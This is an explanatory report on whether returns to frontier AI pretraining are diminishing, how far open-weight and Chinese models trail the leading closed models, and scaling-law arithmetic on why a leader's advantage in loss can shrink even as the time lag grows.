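# AI catch-up and commoditization when returns to frontier pretraining diminish

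## What flattened in AI training, and what did not?

Catch-up in artificial intelligence happens when developers with smaller budgets narrow the gap with the most capable AI models. Those models and the companies that make them are called the frontier. In 2026, the best known of these companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A developer is a follower while its best model is weaker than those at the frontier. When many followers come close, customers can swap one seller's model for another's and sellers end up competing mainly on price, which economists call commoditization.

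A common argument for expecting catch-up and commoditization is that each further increase in the computing power, or compute, used for training improves models less than the one before, so a company that outspends its rivals tenfold gains only a modest lead. Researchers have argued since late 2024 about whether training has flattened in this way, and they often mean different things by "flattened".

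Leaders and followers also tend to distribute their models differently. Most frontier models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer's service or its partners. Many followers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

### From raw text to a reasoning model

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the developer feeds the model large amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Beren, a blogger who has trained models, compares pretraining to using a telescope. A bigger model is like a wider aperture, more data is like a longer exposure, and either one reveals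 fainter features. The model learns common patterns in the text early in training and rare ones late.

Pretraining produces a model that predicts text fluently, and post-training makes it useful. Since September 2024, the most important part of post-training has been reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model works through problems step by step and is rewarded for successful attempts. A model trained this way writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which takes computing power every time somebody asks a question. The developer pays for a training run once, but its spending on inference compute, the computing power used to run the finished model, grows with use.

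Until recently, most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates what goes into AI systems and how capable they are. At that ratio, multiplying post-training compute by ten adds only 9 percent to the total.

### The scaling law

Developers track pretraining by its loss, a penalty that is high when the model gave little probability to the token that actually came next. Loss falls as compute rises, and in its simplest form the relation is:

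L(C) = A·C^(-α) + L0

Here C is training compute, usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in the run. L(C) is the loss at that compute. A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to experiments, and L0 is the error that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly random. Beren notes that a good model often predicts difficult mathematics better than a stranger's blog, which has odd word choices and private names.

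Diminishing returns were part of the scaling law from the start. Only the first term, the avoidable error, can shrink, and multiplying training compute C by ten reduces it to 10^(-α) of its former size. OpenAI researchers measured an α of roughly 0.05 in 2020, which means each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11 percent of the remaining avoidable error. The next tenfold increase takes ten times as much additional compute and removes 11 percent of a smaller remainder.

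Better algorithms and data also lower the loss, without any new chips. Researchers account for this by using effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by those efficiency gains.

Customers also pay for useful skills rather than low loss. Beren stresses that the scaling law strictly relates only model size, the amount of data drawn from a fixed mix, and loss on that same mix. Developers want models that are good at code, mathematics and research. While models are weak, getting better at web text improves all of these, since the web contains some of each. Later, more compute on the same web text still helps with advanced mathematics, but very little, because the model has a great deal of celebrity gossip and forum slang to learn before it reaches such rare material. Developers respond by changing the mix so that models learn the skills they want early, and Beren thinks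 this is much of the reason why small recent models outperform huge ones from a few years ago. Beren labels a lot of this tacit knowledge and gives no measurements for it. If it is right, though, returns in useful skill can diminish while the scaling law for loss holds perfectly.

### Three claims under one name

Someone who says that returns to pretraining have flattened may mean any of these:

- Each tenfold increase in compute buys less than the last, as the formula has always implied.
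- Returns have dropped below the formula, so that a large model comes out worse than its compute should have made it.
- Companies stopped enlarging their pretraining runs because the money did more good elsewhere.

Nobody seriously disputes that pretraining has ordinary diminishing returns. A shortfall against the scaling law's predictions would be significant, because it would hold back every developer, however rich, until someone found a new method. Developers may also shift spending away from pretraining while the scaling law still holds, but that shift lasts only as long as the alternative stays cheap. From outside, all three can look like a run of new models that are no bigger than the old ones, or bigger but not obviously better.

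### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that in the autumn of 2024 journalists began to report that scaling was dead and that AI companies were no longer getting enough from larger pretraining runs. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which had taken roughly ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect on the difficulty of the run, which the team had to spread over several clusters of chips because no single one was large enough. GPT-4.5 cost customers 15 times as much per input token as the everyday model GPT-4o, and 10 times as much per output token.

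Few thought GPT-4.5 was worth the price. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI judged it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Within months, OpenAI said it would remove GPT-4.5 from its API. A mid-2025 forum essay, *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead*, discussed this alongside the disappointing reception of xAI's Grok 3. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's database with an estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. The essay argued that people who had come to expect rapid progress because of scaling should revise that expectation just as firmly. It also said it was describing "a vibe", and it did not measure any shortfall.

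*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, tested whether GPT-4.5 fell short of what its compute predicted. tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months of 2024. Meta's methods had presumably changed little in that time, so the models differed mostly in compute. tmychow fitted a line from compute to benchmark scores and used it to project the scores of a model with ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the line. This is evidence against a shortfall, but it is weaker than it seems. GPT-4.5 came out two years after GPT-4 and should also have gained from better algorithms, which a line fitted to models from a single year leaves out, so it should have beaten the line, not just matched it.

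A reader replying to *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* raises a different objection, that GPT-4.5 was too small a step to judge pretraining by. People compared it with the models of early 2025, some of which had probably used about four times the compute of the original GPT-4, so the step in compute was closer to threefold than tenfold. The reader estimates that the training systems due between 2028 and 2030 would provide 120 to 250 times the compute behind GPT-4.5. A threefold step is weak evidence of what an increase that large would do. GPT-4.5 also had no reasoning training, while some of the models that outperformed it did.

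GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI judged this very likely, although each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before. Wildeford's *GPT-5* reported a consensus among testers with good track records that the model was an incremental improvement. The mathematician Daniel Litt, for example, noticed no real gain in his own work. According to the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training alone.

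Epoch AI's explanation is that reasoning training made a given level of performance cheaper to reach, because it required only about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a company that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get an equal model for $20 million plus the same $2 million. Epoch calls the factor of ten a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. OpenAI did not apply the new method to GPT-4.5 itself because experiments on a larger model take more time and chips, and suitable training problems were scarce. Anthropic was also beating OpenAI at coding, and OpenAI wanted a product to sell that summer.

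OpenAI was also short of chips. By You's estimate in Transformer, it had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP, the size that the old trend implied for GPT-5, would have occupied around half of them for three months. The company also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. SemiAnalysis suggests a more mundane cause, writing that OpenAI has since "fixed their pretraining problems". If OpenAI had trouble carrying out large runs, its small gains are weaker evidence of what a well-executed run would have returned.

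Other evidence suggests that returns to scale are diminishing. Grok 4, xAI's next model, had the largest training run on public record, at about 5×10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, but testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which used less training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was also very large and did not stand out. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told the publication Transformer that xAI lacked its rivals' better algorithms and tried to make up for that with money. He may well be right, in which case these models show that adding compute without good methods helps little. But the results don't establish whether the training methods were weak or the scaling law is weakening.

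This period is hard to interpret because the best models used little extra compute. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. The companies with the best methods mostly did not test whether much larger runs would still bring the expected gains. For 2024 and 2025, the best-supported explanation is that companies shifted spending away from larger pretraining runs. Returns to pretraining may have fallen short, but this is unproven.

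### The larger models of 2026

On April 23, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, codenamed Spud. A headline on the technology site The Next Web called it OpenAI's "first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5", so OpenAI had gone back to pretraining. It is less clear how much compute the model used. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026), OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called it "a new class of intelligence" and a sharper thinker that needs fewer tokens, but that description doesn't indicate the model's size. GPT-5.5 also produced tokens as fast as its predecessor, GPT-5.4. A much larger model would normally be slower, though newer chips could offset the difference.

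Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because of the model's skill at breaking into software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, reports a large improvement over the company's previous best. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks into one score, using a method adapted from Epoch AI, and compared the recent rate of improvement across its models with the earlier rate. Progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the break in the trend. The error bars on Mythos's score are wide, partly because few benchmarks are still hard enough to test it, and Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the faster pace will last.

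The public record does not establish that bigger pretraining works again, although many readers took Mythos as proof that it does. In the system card, Anthropic lists the kinds of training data it used (public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models) and says that substantial post-training followed, but it gives no compute figure or parameter count. It credits the gains it can identify to specific advances by human researchers and keeps the details secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether those advances were in pretraining, reasoning training or the data. Anthropic's later disclosures are no fuller. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, from September 2026, it writes only that pretraining used "large, diverse datasets". Epoch AI can estimate the compute of an undisclosed run from the number of chips and the training time, or by counting the operations that training requires,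 but it needs some facts to start from. In September 2026, its summary of the largest known run still named Grok 4, a model from 2025.

Total spending is a poor guide to the size of a lab's training runs, because little of the budget need go into the run that produces a model. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of that paid for the final training runs of released models, with the rest going to experiments, synthetic training data and other research.

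### The premise in December 2026

AI models are still improving substantially. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best score on Epoch's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models without reasoning training have also improved, at 6 points a year. That lower rate is a crude guide to what pretraining contributes, because it also reflects better data and ordinary post-training, and because companies were choosing smaller models for much of the period. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch had traced the faster trend back to early 2024, about when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall.

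The narrower premise is still true: each further increase in pretraining compute improves models less than the last. This would be so even if every large run of 2026 had gone exactly to plan. Outside a few companies, nobody knows whether returns have also fallen below what the scaling law predicts. GPT-4.5 does not show that they have, and the models that could settle the question were released without the figures needed to check.

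In 2025, Epoch AI already expected the shift of spending to reasoning training to be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could increase the compute for this training tenfold every four months, but thought such growth could not last much more than a year. By then, reasoning training would make up a large part of the total training cost, and tripling its compute would cost nearly as much as tripling all training compute. Epoch expected developers to then return to larger training runs, and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. For a follower, that would end a period in which one of the best ways to improve a model was also one of the cheapest.

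## How far behind the frontier are the followers?

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed ones. Estimates for Chinese models are similar because Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models. The range is wide because researchers use different tests and different rules for when a follower has caught up.

### Time lag and capability gap

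Researchers measure a follower's distance from the frontier in two ways. The time lag is how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current level, and the capability gap is the difference between their scores on the same day.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports both the capability gap and the time lag as of December 3, 2026, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a capability gap of 31 points. The time lag was 93 days, because Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level that much earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

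When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, the lag was 64 days. It later grew to 93 days, although Kimi's score had not changed, because the followers' lag grows by a day every day until one of them releases a better model. The lag is therefore shortest on launch day, and an average over several months is a fairer measure.

Dividing the capability gap by the frontier's rate of improvement gives a rough estimate of followers' lag in time. The frontier has recently improved by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a 7-point gap is a lag of about six months. If the frontier speeds up, followers can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in points widens.

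These lags measure past catch-up, and followers may need more or less time to reach today's frontier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) tried to forecast this in July. scaling01 estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was four to five months behind, but that Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview only about nine months after its April announcement. That forecast was slightly pessimistic, if Raschka's index is a fair guide. By November, seven months after the Mythos announcement, Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Claude Fable 5 on that index, and scaling01 rates Fable 5 about level with Mythos.

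### Epoch AI's estimates

In October 2025, Epoch AI tracked the best scores of closed and open-weight models from January 2023 onward. Open-weight models lagged by an average of 3.5 months, which Epoch reported as "around 3 months", with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap in scores averaged 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. It closed for a while in 2024, when Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

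In May 2026, Epoch AI made a new estimate using a more careful method and put the average lag of open-weight models at four months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, with an interval from 7 to 11. For every day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the frontier model of the time was not significantly better. To account for uncertainty in the index scores, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples.

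The 5 percent rule is generous because a model that is probably weaker can still count as level. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the lag would have been six months. The capability gap suggests a similar lag, since 8 points at 14 points a year is about seven months. Six or seven months is closer than the better-known figure of four to what most people mean when they ask how old a model the follower can match.

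The lag between countries is longer than the open-weight lag. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models had been 7 months behind American ones on average. The lag ranged from 4 months to 14, the time it took a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4. This analysis used a stricter rule for catching up, treating two models as equal only if they were within 1 point of each other. It also grouped models by country, so the Llama models from Meta, an American company, kept the open-weight lag short in 2024 but did not reduce the Chinese lag.

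### The US government's test of DeepSeek

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the Department of Commerce. CAISI (2026) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months.

CAISI combined its results with item response theory, a method from the study of human exams. It treats each model as a student and each benchmark task as an exam question. The probability that model i solves task j is:

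p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

Here θ_i is the model's ability, δ_j is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimated all the abilities and difficulties together from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to five fields. It then scaled abilities so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

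DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on this scale, compared with 999 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The 460-point gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 means GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving.

CAISI ran V4 on nine benchmarks, with these percentages solved:

| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
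| PortBench | Software engineering | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
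| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |

In mathematics and science, V4 matched or nearly matched Opus 4.6, but most of those scores are close to 100 percent, so the tests can barely separate strong models. V4 did much worse on the two held-out benchmarks, whose questions are not public. PortBench, which CAISI built, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 set comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, and some outside companies may have seen its tasks.

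The most obvious objection to the test is that CAISI has an interest in the result, because its parent department promotes the American AI industry. When CAISI published its first test of DeepSeek in September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance. It also reported that V4 cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the most comparable American model, on five of seven benchmarks, which an office writing propaganda would probably have left out.

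Outsiders also can't check PortBench, since CAISI hasn't published the tasks. But publishing them would let developers train on them.

A more serious weakness is that the eight-month estimate depends heavily on three benchmarks. Cybersecurity and abstract reasoning made up two-fifths of the weight, and CAISI tested V4 on only one benchmark in each. The cybersecurity score was estimated from a subset of the tasks. Another reasonable mix of tests could have produced a lag of six or ten months.

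Errors in running the model could also have lowered V4's scores. CAISI ran it on its own rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. That rules out a gross error, but GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so the check could have missed a fault that appears only in long tasks with many steps. These objections cast doubt on the exact figure, but they do little to support DeepSeek's estimate of two months, because V4 was also well behind the two-month-old Opus 4.6 on both held-out tests.

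CAISI's next general test gave a shorter lag, of six months. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. But CAISI had changed the benchmarks and no longer used ARC-AGI-2, so the shorter lag doesn't show that China gained two months between April and June. On PortBench, which was in both tests, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, no better than V4.

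### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of tests can change the estimated gap by months, as happened with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best available models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which means building the visible parts of websites. That ranking came from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Moonshot, K3's developer, published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

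scaling01 calculated K3's lag on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index it was between 1.2 and 1.6 months. On Epoch AI's index it was between 4.4 and 5.3 months, although scaling01 had to estimate K3's score from incomplete results. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was especially good at these. Epoch's index includes tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, on which K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, observes that K3's unofficial Epoch score is exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. K3 was a strong model, then, but it had not erased the American lead.

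Arena votes show some of the smallest gaps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the best American model led the best Chinese one on Arena by 39 points, or 2.7 percent, in March 2026, and concluded that the gap between the countries "has effectively closed". The percentage means little, because Arena scores, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. If they work as chess ratings do, a 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model only about 56 times in 100. But voters mostly judge single answers, and two models can give equally pleasing answers while one is much better at long or difficult work. The report also cites research suggesting that developers can raise their Arena scores by adapting models to the site.

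Contamination makes followers look closer than they are. A model is contaminated when its training data included the test questions. Developers can get a similar benefit legitimately by training on many tasks that resemble a popular benchmark. Private tests reduce the problem. In spring 2026, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. These figures come from about 110 score thresholds, usually 5 percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model to pass it and the first open-weight model to do so. The blogger gleech gives an older example, the Chinese model Yi, whose score dropped on fresh data.

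The private tests have their own problems, several of which exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret avoid a Chinese developer's servers and use other hosting companies, which sometimes run the model with subtle faults. Small choices in the set-up also affect scores. GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10 percent when CAISI tested it without the prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics.

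First-crosser bias also lengthens the measured lag. Scores depend partly on luck, so the first model to pass a threshold was often a lucky one. Testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to get a lucky score early. Closed developers have also had more access to some private tests. OpenAI, for example, had access to part of FrontierMath, which may have brought forward the date when a closed model first reached a given score.

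Unreleased models bias the estimates in the other direction, because all of these measurements count from a closed model's release. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. They estimate that 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's first generally available model of that class. Followers also delay releasing finished models, though probably for less time. The lag would therefore be somewhat longer if measured from the end of training, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

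Given these biases, the private-test figure of 8 to 10 months is probably too high and the public-test figure of 4 to 6 months too low. A lag of 6 to 8 months best fits the evidence from the first half of 2026. Epoch AI's stricter calculation and both of CAISI's tests fall in this range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were about 7 months behind in September on an unusual test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Epoch also found a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities. Raschka's figure of 3 months for December comes from a single index, and the same model could easily be further behind on private tests.

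### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

On the 17 benchmarks the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, and has grown since. The trend is similar on public and private tests, which share no questions, so contamination alone is unlikely to explain it. The gap on Arena has also widened again, although its low point came earlier. Stanford HAI reports that the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 174 points in May 2023, by 7 in August 2024 and by 49 in March 2026. Epoch AI's two estimates, three months and then four, are weak evidence of a trend because Epoch changed its method and the second estimate falls well within the first's margin of error.

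Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reach the opposite conclusion, that catch-up time halves with each era of language models. They identify three eras and test each era's models on benchmarks from that time. An era begins when a closed developer finds a new way to improve models, and others then work out the method and catch up. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview. In the current era of AI agents, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2.

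That is a strong claim to base on a few hand-picked models, and 6 months is much more than half of 8.5. Much of the disagreement comes from how to count R1. Raschka's index has R1 matching an earlier closed model after 130 days, or just over four months, and the 17-benchmark comparison gives it a similar lag. Cloutier and colleagues judged that R1 still fell well short of o1-preview, and they counted o1-preview as matched only when DeepSeek released an improved version of R1 in May 2025. A lag of five or six months in 2026 is a setback if followers were four months behind in early 2025, but clear progress if they were more than eight months behind.

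Launch-day lags are also inconclusive. In Raschka's figures, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro was then only 64 days behind in November, but Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon released it in December.

The evidence does not clearly show whether the gap has widened or narrowed since 2024. The frontier advanced a long way over that period, so followers have been improving about as fast as the leaders. To catch up fully, they would have to improve faster than the leaders for a sustained period. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag could be the start of that, but it is one release measured on one index.

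## Why would diminishing returns shrink a leader's advantage?

Followers can close in on the frontier without matching the leaders' spending. The scaling law implies this for any two companies that increase their compute at the same rate, and under some conditions it holds even when the leader's compute grows much faster. But diminishing returns only limit how far ahead a leader can get, so the follower has to keep improving too for the gap to close.

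### When both budgets grow together

Suppose a leader trains with compute C and a follower trains with C/R, so that R is the ratio between them. Both face the same irreducible error L0, which cancels out of the difference between their losses:

loss gap = A·(C/R)^(-α) − A·C^(-α) = A·C^(-α)·(R^α − 1)

As long as R stays fixed, the factor in the last bracket is constant. C^(-α) falls as the leader's compute grows, so the gap shrinks.

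Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, take their constants from the "Chinchilla" research of 2022: A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L0 = 1.7. With those values, a tenfold difference in compute has these effects:

| Leader's compute (FLOP) | Follower's compute (FLOP) | Leader's loss | Follower's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 10^23 | 1.904 | 1.991 | 0.087 |
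| 10^26 | 10^25 | 1.800 | 1.843 | 0.043 |

Between the two rows, both budgets grow a hundredfold and the gap halves. The follower still has a tenth of the leader's compute and 43 percent more avoidable error. The gap is smaller because the leader's avoidable error has halved, and the gap is still 43 percent of it.

How quickly the gap shrinks depends heavily on the exponent α. With the lower value from OpenAI's 2020 work, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 0.057, compute would have to grow about 190,000-fold to halve the gap.

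### When the leader's budget grows faster

*Meek Models* deals with a harder case for the follower. Its "meek" developer has $1,000 to spend on training, and that budget never changes. The leader starts with the same $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP, but multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Two kinds of progress help both of them. Each year, better hardware provides 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The follower's effective compute therefore grows 3.92-fold a year and the leader's 14-fold. If C0 is the compute they both start with, the gap after t years is:

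loss gap = A·(3.92^t·C0)^(-α) − A·(14^t·C0)^(-α)

The gap is zero at first because the budgets are equal. Then the leader pulls ahead. Later the gap narrows, because the leader has little avoidable error left to remove while the follower's error is still falling. The gap can't exceed the follower's avoidable error, since the leader can't get below L0 however much it spends. So as the follower's avoidable error approaches zero, the gap must too.

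The argument depends on progress that the leader and follower share. If hardware and algorithms stopped improving, the follower's loss would stay where it was, and the gap would widen until the leader's loss reached its floor.

The gap peaks when the two losses are falling at the same speed. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives:

t_peak = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (α·ln 3.57) ≈ 0.66 / (0.155 × 1.27) ≈ 3.3 years

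The gap peaks at about 0.20, when the leader spends roughly $70,000 on a training run. By year ten, the leader spends $336 million and the follower spends $1,000, but the gap has fallen to about 0.09.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts it better, with a 5 percent chance of error. By their formula, the observer needs about 13 tokens when the leader's advantage peaks, 30 in year ten and 220 in year twenty. A human reader would need far more, because an ideal observer sees every probability the models assign. The year-twenty scenario is unrealistic, since the leader would by then be spending $113 trillion on a training run.

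The starting budget does not appear in the formula for the peak. The timing depends on when the follower's budget was last large enough to train a leading model. For $1,000, Gundlach and colleagues put that date at 2017, so the advantage over such a developer peaked around 2020. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023 (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*). By the same reasoning, a developer whose budget stayed at that level would face its widest gap in about 2026.

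### How firm is the date of the peak?

The date of the peak is fairly uncertain because it depends on the exponent. With the older exponent of 0.057, the formula gives a peak after about nine years, which the paper rounds to ten. Other measurements fall in between. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 and cites a similar study that found 0.092 to 0.106. Those values put the peak at about five to five and a half years.

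The peak also depends on the assumed growth rates. Those for hardware and spending are still close to Epoch AI's current estimates, which are that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold. Algorithmic progress is much harder to estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that better algorithms and data together reduce the compute needed for a given capability about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold, the peak would come after two years and be about 40 percent lower. Across Ho's interval, it would come after 1.3 to 3.9 years. These results are rough because Ho's figure includes post-training and refers to capabilities in general, while the formula is about loss.

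Ending the growth in spending would matter less than one might expect. If the leader's budget stopped growing after five years, the loss gap in year ten would be about 0.06 instead of 0.09. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that a stall had little effect on the gap.

They are less confident about newer training methods, because their argument assumes that both developers are learning to predict the same fixed body of human text, in which only so many skills remain to be learned. A leader could use reinforcement learning and synthetic data to teach its model skills it would not learn from human text. Loss may also be the wrong measure, since a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in what models can do.

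### Running a model on a fixed budget

Most people want to use a good model, not train one, and Gundlach and colleagues have a separate, much more favourable result for them. They consider a user who will pay one cent per million tokens. Using the slowest of several published estimates of how fast AI prices fall, they assume that the size of model this user can afford grows ninefold a year, after allowing for techniques that make small models perform like larger ones.

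Under the Chinchilla rule, developers increase training data in proportion to model size, so a model nine times as large takes 81 times the training compute. With better training algorithms included, the effective compute used to train the best model a user can afford to run grows about 227-fold each year, while the leader's effective training compute grows 14-fold. The user soon catches up, and from then on can afford to run the best model in existence.

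That is almost certainly too optimistic about the speed. The calculation double-counts some training progress that the price trend already reflects, although Gundlach and colleagues think this error is small. It also leaves out reasoning models, whose answers can be expensive even at a low price per token. Someone would also still have to train the model and sell it at that price.

The paper's own check against real models gave mixed results, and Gundlach and colleagues called the data inconclusive. They compared the best model priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens with the best model at any price. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the two converged quickly. But when they compared models by number of parameters, a stand-in for training compute, the difference looked constant or even seemed to grow.

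The price comparison supports the result about running models more than the one about training them. Its largest gap came in 2023 and 2024, but the training formula predicts that the gap for models with 7 billion parameters will peak around 2027. Some convergence was also inevitable because MMLU-Pro scores cannot exceed 100 percent. The parameter comparison is no better a test, because developers now train small models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, or on the outputs of larger models.

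### Why the time lag can grow while the gap shrinks

The time lag follows a different rule. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute reaches the leader's current level when its own effective compute has grown tenfold. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, a deficit of R takes this long to make up:

time lag = ln R / ln g years

The lag depends only on the size of the deficit in effective compute and how fast effective compute grows. The exponent α doesn't affect it, because two developers with the same effective compute get the same loss however steeply returns diminish. With R = 10 and 14-fold growth a year, the lag is about 10 months. If both companies stopped raising their budgets, only improvements in hardware and algorithms would add effective compute. Growth would fall to 3.9-fold a year, and the lag would rise to about 20 months.

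Such a slowdown would leave the loss gap unchanged on the day it began, because the gap depends only on C and R. Over the next 20 months, the measured lag would increase from 10 months to 20, while both companies' effective compute would grow tenfold and the loss gap would shrink by 30 percent. Someone who tracked only the lag would conclude that the follower was falling further behind.

Long construction times and a limit on the useful length of training runs are practical reasons to expect growth in compute to slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a company can buy chips in about half a year, but that building a very large data centre takes two to three years and building a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI's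 *Longest training run* suggests that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile and that developers will reach this limit around 2027.

In the *Meek Models* scenario, the follower's budget never grows. Its effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year while the leader's grows 14-fold, so it falls nearly six months further behind each year. By year ten it is almost five years behind, although the gap in loss is less than half its peak.

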